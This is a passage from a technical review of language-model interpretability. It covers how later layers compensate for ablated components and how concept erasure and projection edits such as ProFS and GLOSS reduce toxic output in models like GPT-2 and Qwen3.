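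Measuring self-repair requires two quantities. A component's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of a given next token, before the model turns scores into probabilities. It is the dot product of the component's output with the token's stored vector, apart from a scaling factor. The total effect is the change in the token's score when the experimenter replaces the component's output and lets all later layers recompute. If no later component responded, the total effect would equal the change in the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore define

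self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the component's direct effect

For example, suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token. Ablating the head changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later components have made up for 60% of the loss. The same calculation works for toxicity if we measure the push along the toxic direction instead of the token's score.

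McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 prompts such as one asking which sport a baseball player played. For each prompt, they ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt, and tracked the score of the model's top answer. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to that answer's score than before. They named this the Hydra effect.

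Some late feed-forward layers also responded to the ablation, lowering the top answer's score less than they did in the intact model. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

If later layers compensated for the loss of toxic neurons as much as they did for the attention layers that McGrath and colleagues removed, and the toxicity score changed in proportion to the push toward toxic words, the 15% drop that Duan and colleagues measured in GPT-2 would have been 50% without compensation. Neither assumption is safe, because whole attention layers differ a good deal from 500 scattered neurons, and a small change in the push can have a large effect on which word the model picks.

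### Normalisation and erasure

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B, and measured next-token prediction on The Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the missing head, was common but imperfect, and it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated, and the model predicted better without the head. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms behind self-repair.

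One is normalisation. Before computing token scores, the model divides the final residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′, which amplifies everything that remains. When the head feeds only into the final stream, the change in a token's score is

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

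If the original score is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the direct effect falls by 0.5, the score changes by (0.02 × 15) − (1.02 × 0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half the loss without any change in the output of later neurons or heads. On average, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure Rushing and Nanda treat as rough.

Zeroing is particularly prone to this problem. Zeroing one head of Pythia-160M shortened the stream on every token tested, while substituting the head's output from another text shortened it on 91% of tokens. Duan and colleagues zeroed their toxic neurons, so normalisation may have strengthened any remaining push towards slurs. Normalisation can't create such a push, because it only rescales what is already in the stream.

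The other mechanism involves what Rushing and Nanda call erasure neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

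### Counterweights that were already active

An erasure neuron already opposes the head in the intact model and opposes it less once the head is removed. A true backup component would become active only after the loss. Both can keep the output almost unchanged, so removing the head completely can't tell them apart. Weakening the head by degrees can, because an opposing component should respond in proportion, while a backup should stay inactive until the loss is large enough.

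In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran this test on factual judgements. They asked four instruction-tuned models (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters) to label statements true or false. Each statement was paired with another that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the gap between the scores for the right and wrong labels.

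They then set each core neuron's activation to a series of values v and expressed each value as a dose:

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

where a is the neuron's normal activation on the statement and m is the midpoint between that activation and the one on the partner statement. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the activation it would have on the partner. At each dose they measured the contribution E of later components to the correct answer. The measurements roughly fitted a straight line:

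E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the core neurons, and γ is its response to them. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning it opposes the core neurons' signal. One counterweight's contribution in Gemma went from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 as the dose fell. The sign changed because the core neurons push toward the wrong answer at negative doses, so opposing them pushes toward the right one.

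Of the 81 later components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core neurons. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then tested it at ½ and −½, where the median error was within 9% of the component's range. They repeated the analysis on a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Earlier researchers had reported backup heads for this task. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

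This is good evidence that much of the apparent self-repair in these tasks comes from opposition already present in the intact model. It is weaker evidence on whether true backups exist. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output promotes or suppresses words to do with truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for the whole model. They also fitted lines to averages over hundreds of statements, and if a backup switched on at a different dose for each statement, the average could still look like a straight line. The straight line also stopped holding past a dose of −1.

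In their experiments, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, which also disagrees with Rushing and Nanda's results. The difference may come from the type of ablation. Replacing a neuron's activation with its activation on a partner statement need not shorten the residual stream, while zeroing a component often does. The 4.5% figure therefore doesn't show how much normalisation matters when an experimenter zeroes toxic neurons.

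The dose formula also shows how misleading zeroing can be. If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, the midpoint is 4 and setting the activation to zero is a dose of −4, which does far more than remove the signal. Zeroing a toxic neuron in GPT-2 can instead strengthen its signal. If its activation is −0.05 on toxic text and −0.15 on matched harmless text, zero is a dose of 2, which doubles the toxic signal. These activations are invented, but most of GPT-2's toxic neurons do have slightly negative activations on average.

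Counterweights would change the reconstruction argument if they also act on toxicity. Suppose toxic neurons add 150 to the push towards slurs and later counterweights subtract 60 in response. Deleting the toxic neurons also removes that response, so the total push falls by only 90. The surviving neurons' activations change, as they would if new toxic combinations had formed, but this change is predictable from the intact model. A search for leftover toxic vectors wouldn't find the counterweights, because they needn't promote slurs.

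### An experiment that would separate the explanations

We can't distinguish these explanations from the toxicity score alone. A better test would measure how much each component contributes along the toxic direction before and after the deletion.

The experimenter would first let the intact GPT-2 Medium continue the challenge prompts and save the text. They would then run exactly this text through the intact model and through a copy with the 500 toxic neurons silenced. Using the same text matters, because otherwise the two models would soon be processing different words. For every attention head and every remaining neuron, the experimenter would take the dot product of its output with the toxic direction t in both runs. They would also record the length of the final stream. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

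| Source of the surviving toxicity | Push along t before deletion | Push along t after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly aligned neurons | Positive in total | About the same |
| Attention heads | Positive | About the same, or slightly lower |
| Counterweights | Negative | Closer to zero |
| Backups or new combinations | Near zero | Positive |
| Normalisation | Positive in total | About the same, but in a shorter stream |

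Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the recorded pushes would show how much each contributes. Repeating the test with the toxic neurons at 75%, 50% and 25% of their normal activation would help distinguish counterweights from backups. The experimenter should look at individual prompts as well as averages, because averaging can make sudden switches look like a steady, linear change. Silencing 500 random neurons with outputs of similar size would show which changes are specific to toxic neurons.

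The dot products measure only direct contributions along t. An early head might add nothing along t and still cause later neurons to promote a slur, and t itself comes from a probe trained on the last layer. The experimenter would therefore also need to repeat the earlier test, in which the surviving neurons keep their activations from the intact run, and extend it to the attention heads and the normalisation factor. If the probability of a slur drops sharply when one of these is held at its value from the intact run, its response to the removal was helping to sustain the toxicity.

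## What erasing a subspace guarantees in theory

As in the toy layer, projection guarantees that an edited layer cannot write in the deleted directions, whatever its activations. Neuron deletion can't guarantee this. The guarantee holds for a subspace of any size, even if an attacker designs a prompt to activate the worst possible combination of neurons.

The guarantee covers directions, however, and not words. A token's score, the dot product of its stored vector e with the final residual stream h, splits into two parts:

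e · h = (Pe) · (Ph) + (e − Pe) · (h − Ph)

P is the same matrix as in the ProFS edit, so Pe and Ph are the parts of e and h that lie inside the toxic subspace. Removing the subspace from h sets Ph to zero and leaves the rest of h unchanged. If a slur's vector has length 1 and its component inside the subspace has length 0.6, the component outside has length 0.8, and the model can still raise the slur's score through that component.

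One way to narrow this gap is to choose the subspace by its effect on the output. For many toxic tokens, *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) computes the direction in which a small change to h would raise the token's log-probability fastest. Singular value decomposition then gives the k directions that best summarise these. Just before the output layer, the method replaces h with h − βPh, where β is between 0 and 1. Setting β to 1 removes all of h's component in the subspace, whether it came from a neuron or an attention head, and setting β to 0.5 removes half of it.

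### How many directions one label needs

Duan and colleagues argue that an edit must remove the entire toxic subspace, but their argument doesn't establish how large that subspace is. Most of the relevant theory comes from work on concept erasure, where researchers try to remove information about a label, such as gender, from a model's internal vectors so that classifiers can no longer predict the label from them.

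*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier to predict a label, then projects the classifier's weight vector out of the data, which makes that classifier useless. It repeats this with new classifiers until no linear classifier does better than guessing. The researchers tested it on GloVe, a collection of vectors for individual words, in which a linear classifier could at first tell male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 54.4% after 10 rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions based on pairs such as "he" and "she" instead left it at 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender takes up dozens to hundreds of directions.

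The high count is mostly a product of the method, so it gives little reason to expect, by analogy, that toxicity needs a very large subspace. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no linear classifier beats a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average vector. A linear classifier's average output on a class depends only on that class's average vector, and with the usual training losses, which are convex, variation around that average cannot lower the expected loss. So a linear classifier can do no better than give every input the same output when the class averages are equal, but some linear classifier can exploit any difference between them.

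A yes-or-no label splits the data into two groups, so removing the single direction that joins their averages is enough. Iterative projection takes more rounds because a classifier's weight vector usually points in a different direction, tilted towards directions in which the data vary little. Removing that vector leaves part of the difference between the averages in place. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), one projection along the difference hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and it disturbed the remaining word vectors less.

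LEACE, the method that Belrose and colleagues derived from their theorem, also keeps the edit as small as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the data, W rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction, Q projects onto the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions. It removed 17 dimensions to erase information about 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions and still left some of that information readable.

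An edit of rank one could therefore reduce any linear toxicity probe on GPT-2's last layer to guessing, including the one with 94% accuracy. The guarantee holds only on the texts used to fit the edit. On new texts the averages will differ slightly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the square of this difference, in the rescaled space, grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting texts. For GPT-2 Medium, that ratio is about 1 with 500 pairs of sentences and about 0.002 with half a million Jigsaw comments.

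The guarantee also applies at only one point in the network, because later layers can compute the label again from the information that remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted a separate edit for every layer, running the edited vectors through each layer before fitting the next edit. When they erased parts of speech from Llama 7B this way, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size had no effect. They did not try a concept as narrow as toxicity.

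### What a non-linear reader can recover

Two classes can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a model represents harmless texts as (−1, 0) or (1, 0) and toxic texts as (−3, 2) or (3, 2), all equally often. The averages are (0, 0) and (0, 2), so the edit deletes the second coordinate. Harmless texts are now at −1 or 1 and toxic texts at −3 or 3. Both averages are 0, and a linear classifier trained in the usual way will learn to ignore its input. But two ReLU neurons are enough to recover the label:

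ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(−x − 2)

This value is 1 for every toxic text and 0 for every harmless one. The next feed-forward layer has thousands of neurons that could also compute this value and write a toxic direction back into the residual stream.

The example also shows that "no better than guessing" refers to expected loss, not accuracy. Labeling every text above 2 as toxic is right for three quarters of the texts. A linear classifier can't turn this accuracy into a lower loss, because it loses on the toxic texts at −3 whatever it gains on those at 3.

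Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, pointed out that even a model's output layer can bring back a label that linear erasure has removed. Suppose toxic contexts put the final stream at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and harmless ones put it at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0). Now suppose that four words have these same four points as their stored vectors, and that the words at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are slurs. Each word's average score is 0 in both kinds of context. But when the stream is at (1, 1), the slur at that point scores 2 and the other words score 0, 0 and −2, so the slur is the most likely output. In harmless contexts, a slur is never the most likely output. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell proved that, under certain assumptions, this kind of leak is impossible when the output is a choice between two options, but a language model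 chooses among tens of thousands.

Real word vectors retain a lot of information after such edits. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, studied vectors from which earlier researchers had removed a gender direction, roughly "he" minus "she". They took the 500 words most associated with men and the 500 most associated with women, and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the original gender association for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A word like "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the gender association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the edit.

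Much of the gender information that survived was probably linear. The clustering algorithm, k-means, separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could have separated them too. The earlier researchers had derived their gender direction from ten word pairs, and it evidently missed much of the difference between the two groups' averages. Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction provides a way to measure a word's gender association but doesn't determine it. Removing only one probe's direction could likewise leave much of the linear information about toxicity in place.

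*Null It Out* tests non-linear recovery more cleanly. After the 35 rounds, linear classifiers identified gender with 49.3% accuracy, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Yet a non-linear classifier of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one classifier's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone.

### One label or several kinds

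Erasing a single direction may also not be enough because toxicity includes several kinds of content. Suppose harmless texts average (0, 0), threats average (2, 0) and sexual insults average (0, 2). If the two toxic kinds are equally common, toxic texts average (1, 1). Projecting out the direction (1, 1) moves the average for threats to (1, −1) and the average for sexual insults to (−1, 1). Toxic texts now have the same average as harmless ones, so a linear probe for toxicity learns nothing, but a probe for threats still works. Erasing both kinds takes two directions. In general, erasing k kinds of toxic text takes at most k directions, because together with harmless text they make k + 1 classes.

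The number can be much smaller than k if the kinds overlap. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harmful content, from racial hate to employment scams. The 55 directions spanned a subspace of very low rank, and steering along its dominant direction alone nearly eliminated harmful output.

In the earlier version of their paper, Duan and colleagues collected candidate directions from every layer and kept the five that scored highest against a list of bad words. These came from middle and late layers, and their pairwise cosine similarities were close to 1. Five directions that nearly coincide span little more than one dimension, so the result is better evidence for a shared direction than for the toxic subspace, shared by the whole model, that Duan and colleagues inferred. Choosing directions by bad words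 also favours swearing over other kinds of toxicity.

Hostility without swear words may be harder to capture. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes a failed attempt to find a toxic direction using ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and benign statements about minority groups. Ablating one candidate made the model's output unintelligible. Ablating the difference between the averages stopped outright refusals, but the model still wouldn't produce toxic text. The experimenters were trying to elicit toxicity, so their failure doesn't rule out a direction that could suppress it.

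### Erasing non-linear information

Protecting a label against every possible reader need not cost much in theory. According to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), a perfectly erased vector Z can retain at most

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

where X is the original vector, A is the label, and H(X | A) is the information in X beyond what A already gives. For a yes-or-no label, the unavoidable loss is therefore at most one bit per vector. The result assumes a finite number of possible vectors, none of which occurs in both classes, and the bound may be out of reach for real data.

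Belrose and colleagues conjecture that finding such an edit is intractable unless we know in detail how the data arose, because in the worst case a network could encode the label as if by encryption. Some earlier methods mapped the vectors into a larger space and erased the label linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this protects only against linear readers in that larger space. Their own method gradually reduces a measure of statistical dependence that also detects non-linear relationships. It preserved more useful information in vectors from more capable models, which separate different concepts better.

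The number of dimensions removed matters more in the non-linear case than in the linear one. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) found that a concept became steadily harder to recover as they kept fewer dimensions. This favours removing a larger subspace if later layers use toxicity information non-linearly, though removing more dimensions also loses more of the other information.

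*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions under which non-linear erasure is perfect. The method trains one network to compress a vector into a code, and another to reconstruct the vector from the code and the label. If the reconstruction is exact and the code is statistically independent of the label, the code contains no information about the label and keeps as much as possible of everything else. The proof assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the label, which is doubtful for toxicity because it tends to occur with anger and slang. Training on finite data also may not achieve exact reconstruction or independence.

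They also used the method to steer Qwen2.5-7B away from toxic text on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and compared it with simpler edits. The table shows settings where the continuations were about equally relevant to the prompts. Perplexity here measures how well the unedited model predicts the continuations.

| Edit | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 3.44 |
| Match the averages | 0.095 | 3.74 |
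| Match the averages and covariances | 0.078 | 3.94 |
| Non-linear | 0.074 | 3.81 |

Matching the averages achieved about three quarters of the non-linear edit's reduction, so most of the benefit came from a simple shift. However, Simai and colleagues edited the final layer, after which no feed-forward layer could use the remaining non-linear information. The gap between the methods might be wider in a middle layer.

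### When toxic and useful directions overlap

Projecting out a toxic direction also removes part of any useful direction that overlaps with it. If the cosine between the two is c, the useful direction keeps √(1 − c²) of its length. It loses about 0.5% of its length at a cosine of 0.1 and 40% at a cosine of 0.8.

He and colleagues proved that some damage is unavoidable when the erased label is correlated with a useful one. Suppose 80% of toxic texts are angry but only 20% of harmless ones are, and the model has a linear anger score that averages 1 for angry texts and 0 for calm ones. The score then averages 0.8 for toxic texts and 0.2 for harmless ones, and linear erasure must make these averages equal. If it does so by shifting the scores of toxic texts, they have to fall by 0.6:

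| Text | Anger score before | Anger score after |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, harmless | 0 | 0 |
| Angry, harmless | 1 | 1 |
| Calm, toxic | 0 | −0.6 |
| Angry, toxic | 1 | 0.4 |

The model now underestimates the anger in toxic texts. Worse, the anger score now helps predict toxicity, because among angry texts the toxic ones score 0.4 and the harmless ones 1. He and colleagues tested this on images, not language. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, their predicted losses tracked the measured ones.

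They suggest instead removing the difference between toxic and harmless texts separately within the angry group and within the calm group. For two yes-or-no labels, this means removing at most two directions. This intentionally leaves some toxicity readable overall, because anger is a clue to it. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents another extension of LEACE, which erases the unwanted label while keeping the useful label's covariance with the vectors unchanged. He and colleagues show that this method can't avoid the conflict either, and toxicity would stay readable within at least one of the groups.

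The amount of overlap also depends on the training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's direction. They trained a tiny model to represent 12 features in a four-dimensional residual stream, so the directions had to overlap. As they added training data for a rare feature, its entanglement fell. A model trained on little abusive text might likewise represent toxicity in directions it mainly uses for something else.

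They then trained versions of the open model Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. To reduce toxicity, they shifted the outputs of 30 attention heads away from toxic directions. Suppression worked best when 4chan made up 10% of the data. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 and the loss on ordinary web text, where an increase means the model has been damaged.

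| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic. But weak steering lowered its score on RealToxicityPrompts to 20.1 and raised its loss by only 0.03, while the clean model needed medium steering, which raised its loss by 0.12, to reach about the same score. With stronger steering, the two models had similar scores on these prompts at a similar loss, but the 4chan model kept a large advantage on ToxiGen. DPO also worked better on the 4chan model, which scored 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 29.7 for the clean model.

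Reduced overlap is a plausible explanation, but Li and colleagues didn't measure entanglement in Olmo. They found that linear probes on its attention heads detected toxicity more accurately after training on 4chan, by about one percentage point on average. They steered the model while it was running and didn't project anything out of its weights, so we don't yet know whether toxicity would be easier to remove permanently from such a model.

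## Experiments that remove directions and subspaces

Subtracting a single direction from GPT-2's last layer lowers toxicity far more than silencing hundreds of neurons. Lee and colleagues subtracted one of three directions: the probe's weight vector, the value vector of neuron 770 in layer 19, or a direction that summarises the 128 toxic value vectors. They scaled each one to raise perplexity about as much as DPO did.

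| Vector subtracted | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| Probe | 0.245 | 23.6 | 0.193 |
| Value vector of neuron 770 | 0.305 | 23.3 | 0.192 |
| Summary of 128 value vectors | 0.268 | 23.5 | 0.193 |
| None, but trained with DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 | 0.195 |

The probe direction removed 46% of the toxicity, compared with 54% for DPO. F1, the overlap with the original Wikipedia text, hardly moved.

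Subtracting the value vector of neuron 770 cut toxicity by a third. When Duan and colleagues silenced the 500 most toxic neurons in the same model, toxicity fell by only about 15%, though they used a different scorer. Silencing a neuron removes only what that neuron was adding, which in GPT-2 is often close to nothing, while subtracting its vector reduces the total push from all components. Suppose the total push towards slurs is 12 and neuron 770 supplies 0.5 of it. Silencing the neuron leaves 11.5, while subtracting 5 from the total leaves 7. The subtraction experiment therefore shows that the direction can control toxicity, but not that neuron 770 was producing much of it.

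After the subtraction, the swear words dropped in rank but didn't always disappear. The most likely continuation of "You are such a piece of" changed from a swear word to "work", and the swear word moved to second. For "Holy", the top five continuations became "Cow", "Grail", "cow", an exclamation mark and "Cross".

### ProFS: a separate subspace for each layer

Unlike subtraction, projection removes only what is present, and it can remove several directions at once. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) tried an early version on BERT in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*. To make pairs of sentences that differed only in toxicity, they masked the words of a toxic sentence one by one until a classifier put its probability of being toxic below 0.25. They then found the main directions in which the pairs differed and removed them from the sentence vectors, after which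 almost no toxic vectors remained. They tested this with classifiers instead of generated text because generating words would have added its own effects, so their result doesn't show that a model would write less toxic text.

ProFS, the weight edit by Uppaal and colleagues, does target generation. It finds its toxic directions separately for each layer, from the differences between paired toxic and non-toxic sentences. Before looking for the main directions, it centres each difference d by removing the average direction μ of the non-toxic sentences:

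d − (d · μ)μ/|μ|²

The reasoning is that a sentence's vector is roughly a sum of parts:

x⁺ = a⁺μ + toxic part + context + noise
x⁻ = a⁻μ + context + noise

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are numbers. Taking the difference cancels the context, and centring removes what is left of μ, which leaves the toxic part and some noise. The noise varies from pair to pair, so the directions that many pairs share should be the toxic ones.

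In practice the context doesn't cancel completely. The pairs come from Lee and colleagues, whose toxic versions share only an opening with the originals. In one pair about netball associations, one text goes on to discuss an investigations policy and the other a cancelled tournament, and neither is toxic. Such mismatches may be one reason the lower-ranked directions tend to correspond to topics.

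To decide how many directions to remove, Uppaal and colleagues first used a statistical method for separating signal from noise, which most often suggested two or three. They then chose the final number by cross-validation, removing 2 directions per layer from GPT-2 Medium and 10 per layer from larger models. With 500 pairs, toxicity in GPT-2 fell 44%, from 0.480 to 0.268, and perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. Across three runs on different samples of pairs, the standard deviation in toxicity was about 0.009.

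DPO only reduced toxicity to 0.364 in the same comparison, but Uppaal and colleagues trained it on just 2,000 pairs. When Lee and colleagues trained until the model stopped improving, after about 6,000 pairs, DPO removed 54% of the toxicity and raised perplexity by 7.5%. ProFS removed 44% and raised perplexity by 9.4%. Fully trained DPO therefore looks at least as good. ProFS has a clear advantage when data are scarce. With 50 pairs, it reduced toxicity to 0.306, while DPO left it at 0.474.

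ProFS also tolerates wrong labels. Swapping the toxic and non-toxic sentences in a pair changes the difference d to −d. This doesn't affect the directions that singular value decomposition finds, because they depend on the sum of ddᵀ over all pairs, and (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ. With half the labels swapped, ProFS still reduced toxicity to 0.282, while DPO raised it to 0.514.

The same algebra means that ProFS does not identify which end of a direction is toxic. This doesn't matter for a projection, which removes the whole line. It may even help, because the edit then also covers neurons that promote slurs when their activation is negative. But ProFS also removes any other consistent difference between the paired sentences, so if the toxic ones are consistently more informal, the edit removes some informality too.

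### What happens without centring, or in the wrong layers

Centring is essential to ProFS. When Uppaal and colleagues left it out, toxicity in GPT-2 fell to 0.099, far below the full method's result and the lowest in the study, but perplexity more than tripled, to 94.9. The three samples of the model's text include a made-up Latin name and repeated code fragments, and one of them still contains a swear word. Without centring, the first singular direction of the differences is almost the same as the average direction μ, so one of the two directions that ProFS removes is the one the model uses for commas and words like "the".

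The choice of layers matters nearly as much.

| Layers edited in GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.480 | 29.7 |
| 1–10 | 0.746 | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 0.448 | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 0.320 | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 0.268 | 32.5 |
| 1–24 | 0.498 | 46.3 |

Editing the first ten layers with ProFS made the model much more toxic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the edit removes toxic content there. Either the directions ProFS finds in early layers aren't toxic, or changing the residual stream there disrupts later layers. The main result comes from editing layers 15 to 24. Editing layers 10 to 20 may be a better tradeoff, since it gives three quarters of that reduction in toxicity with a quarter of the rise in perplexity.

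### GLOSS: one subspace for the whole model

Duan and colleagues argue that ProFS goes wrong because the toxic signal in most layers is too weak to estimate a subspace from. They extracted the top direction in every layer of GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B from 500 pairs and projected it onto the vocabulary. In GPT-2, the direction promotes swear words in the middle layers, but it promotes "Painter" and "favour" in the first layer, single letters in the second-to-last, and "and" and "the" in the last. The last two layers are among those that ProFS edits.

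Their own method, GLOSS, starts from the same differences but pools them:

1. Extract the top few directions from the feed-forward output of every layer, as ProFS does.
2. Score each direction by the share of its top m tokens that appear on a list of bad words.
3. Keep the directions whose score lies well above the average, by one or two standard deviations depending on the model.
4. Summarise the survivors with principal component analysis, keeping enough components to account for 75% to 80% of their variation.
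5. Project these components out of the value vectors, using the same projection in every edited layer.

For example, if the scores average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a cut-off two standard deviations above the average is 0.25. With m = 20, a direction needs at least six listed words to pass the cut-off. Duan and colleagues note that a classifier could replace the list.

They tested GLOSS on six models, using the challenge prompts and Detoxify. The table also shows how many directions GLOSS removed and how much each edit raised perplexity.

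| Model | Directions removed by GLOSS | Toxicity: unedited | Toxicity: ProFS | Toxicity: GLOSS | Perplexity: ProFS | Perplexity: GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12 of 2,560 | 0.471 | 0.277 | 0.262 | +24% | +18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 4,096 | 0.452 | 0.317 | 0.253 | +18% | +7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 of 5,120 | 0.469 | 0.227 | 0.214 | +11% | +5% |
| GPT-J-6B | 5 of 4,096 | 0.453 | 0.374 | 0.283 | +10% | +8% |
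| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 4,096 | 0.427 | 0.296 | 0.245 | +19% | +15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 of 3,584 | 0.424 | 0.231 | 0.228 | +19% | +10% |

In all six models, GLOSS reduced toxicity more than the other weight edits and the fine-tuning methods, and it raised perplexity less than ProFS did. It cut toxicity by 38% to 54%, leaving roughly half. On a second set of about 1,500 English prompts, from the multilingual collection PolygloToxicityPrompts, the cuts ranged from 38% in GPT-J to 78% in Qwen3-8B.

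The removed directions never make up more than half a percent of the total. Most of the strongest ones promote swear words or sexual terms, as intended, but some also promote ordinary words. The first direction in GPT-J also promotes "album" and "albums", and the second in Llama promotes "male" and "female" alongside words for sexual violence. Projecting out these directions must make the model slightly less likely to produce the ordinary words where they belong.

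A control experiment makes it unlikely that general damage explains the lower toxicity. Duan and colleagues removed random subspaces of the same size, perpendicular to the toxic one. Toxicity barely changed in any model (from 0.452 to 0.462 in Qwen3-8B), although perplexity rose at least as much as with GLOSS. The size of that rise is puzzling, because eight random directions hold on average only 0.2% of a vector's squared length in a 4,096-dimensional model, yet removing them raised the perplexity of Qwen3-8B by 30%. In the LEACE paper, erasing small random subspaces from Llama 7B had no observed effect.

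Removing more directions lowered toxicity further but raised perplexity, as did starting the edit in earlier layers. For Qwen3-14B, Duan and colleagues found the best compromise when they started somewhere between layers 8 and 16. Perplexity doesn't reflect all of the damage to the output. In Qwen3-14B it rose by only 5%, but consistency, which measures how closely the output matches a Wikipedia text on the same subject, fell from 0.486 to 0.378. One sample from the edited Qwen3-8B has a toxicity score of 0.012 but repeats "I'm not interested in your business" four times in a row.

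### Is the toxic subspace really shared?

GLOSS's better results don't show whether toxicity occupies one subspace throughout the model. Duan and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that it does, but each has a weakness.

In a transfer test, they took a toxic direction d from a middle layer, added 100d to the average activation x of the first or last layer, and projected the sum onto the vocabulary. The top tokens changed from harmless fragments to swear words, which they consider strong evidence that layers share toxic directions. But the projection is linear:

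E(x + αd) = Ex + αEd

where E is the matrix of stored token vectors. If α is large enough, the second term outweighs the first and the top tokens are those of d, whatever x is and whichever layer it comes from. The result says little about whether the first or last layer ever writes anything along d.

Duan and colleagues also compared the top directions of different layers. Some neighbouring layers, such as 13 and 14 in GPT-2, had directions with a cosine similarity close to 1, while other pairs of layers were much less alike. They take this to mean that all layers share several distinct toxic directions. However, a single direction that changes gradually from layer to layer would produce a similar pattern, and in that case it would be better to tailor the edit to each layer.

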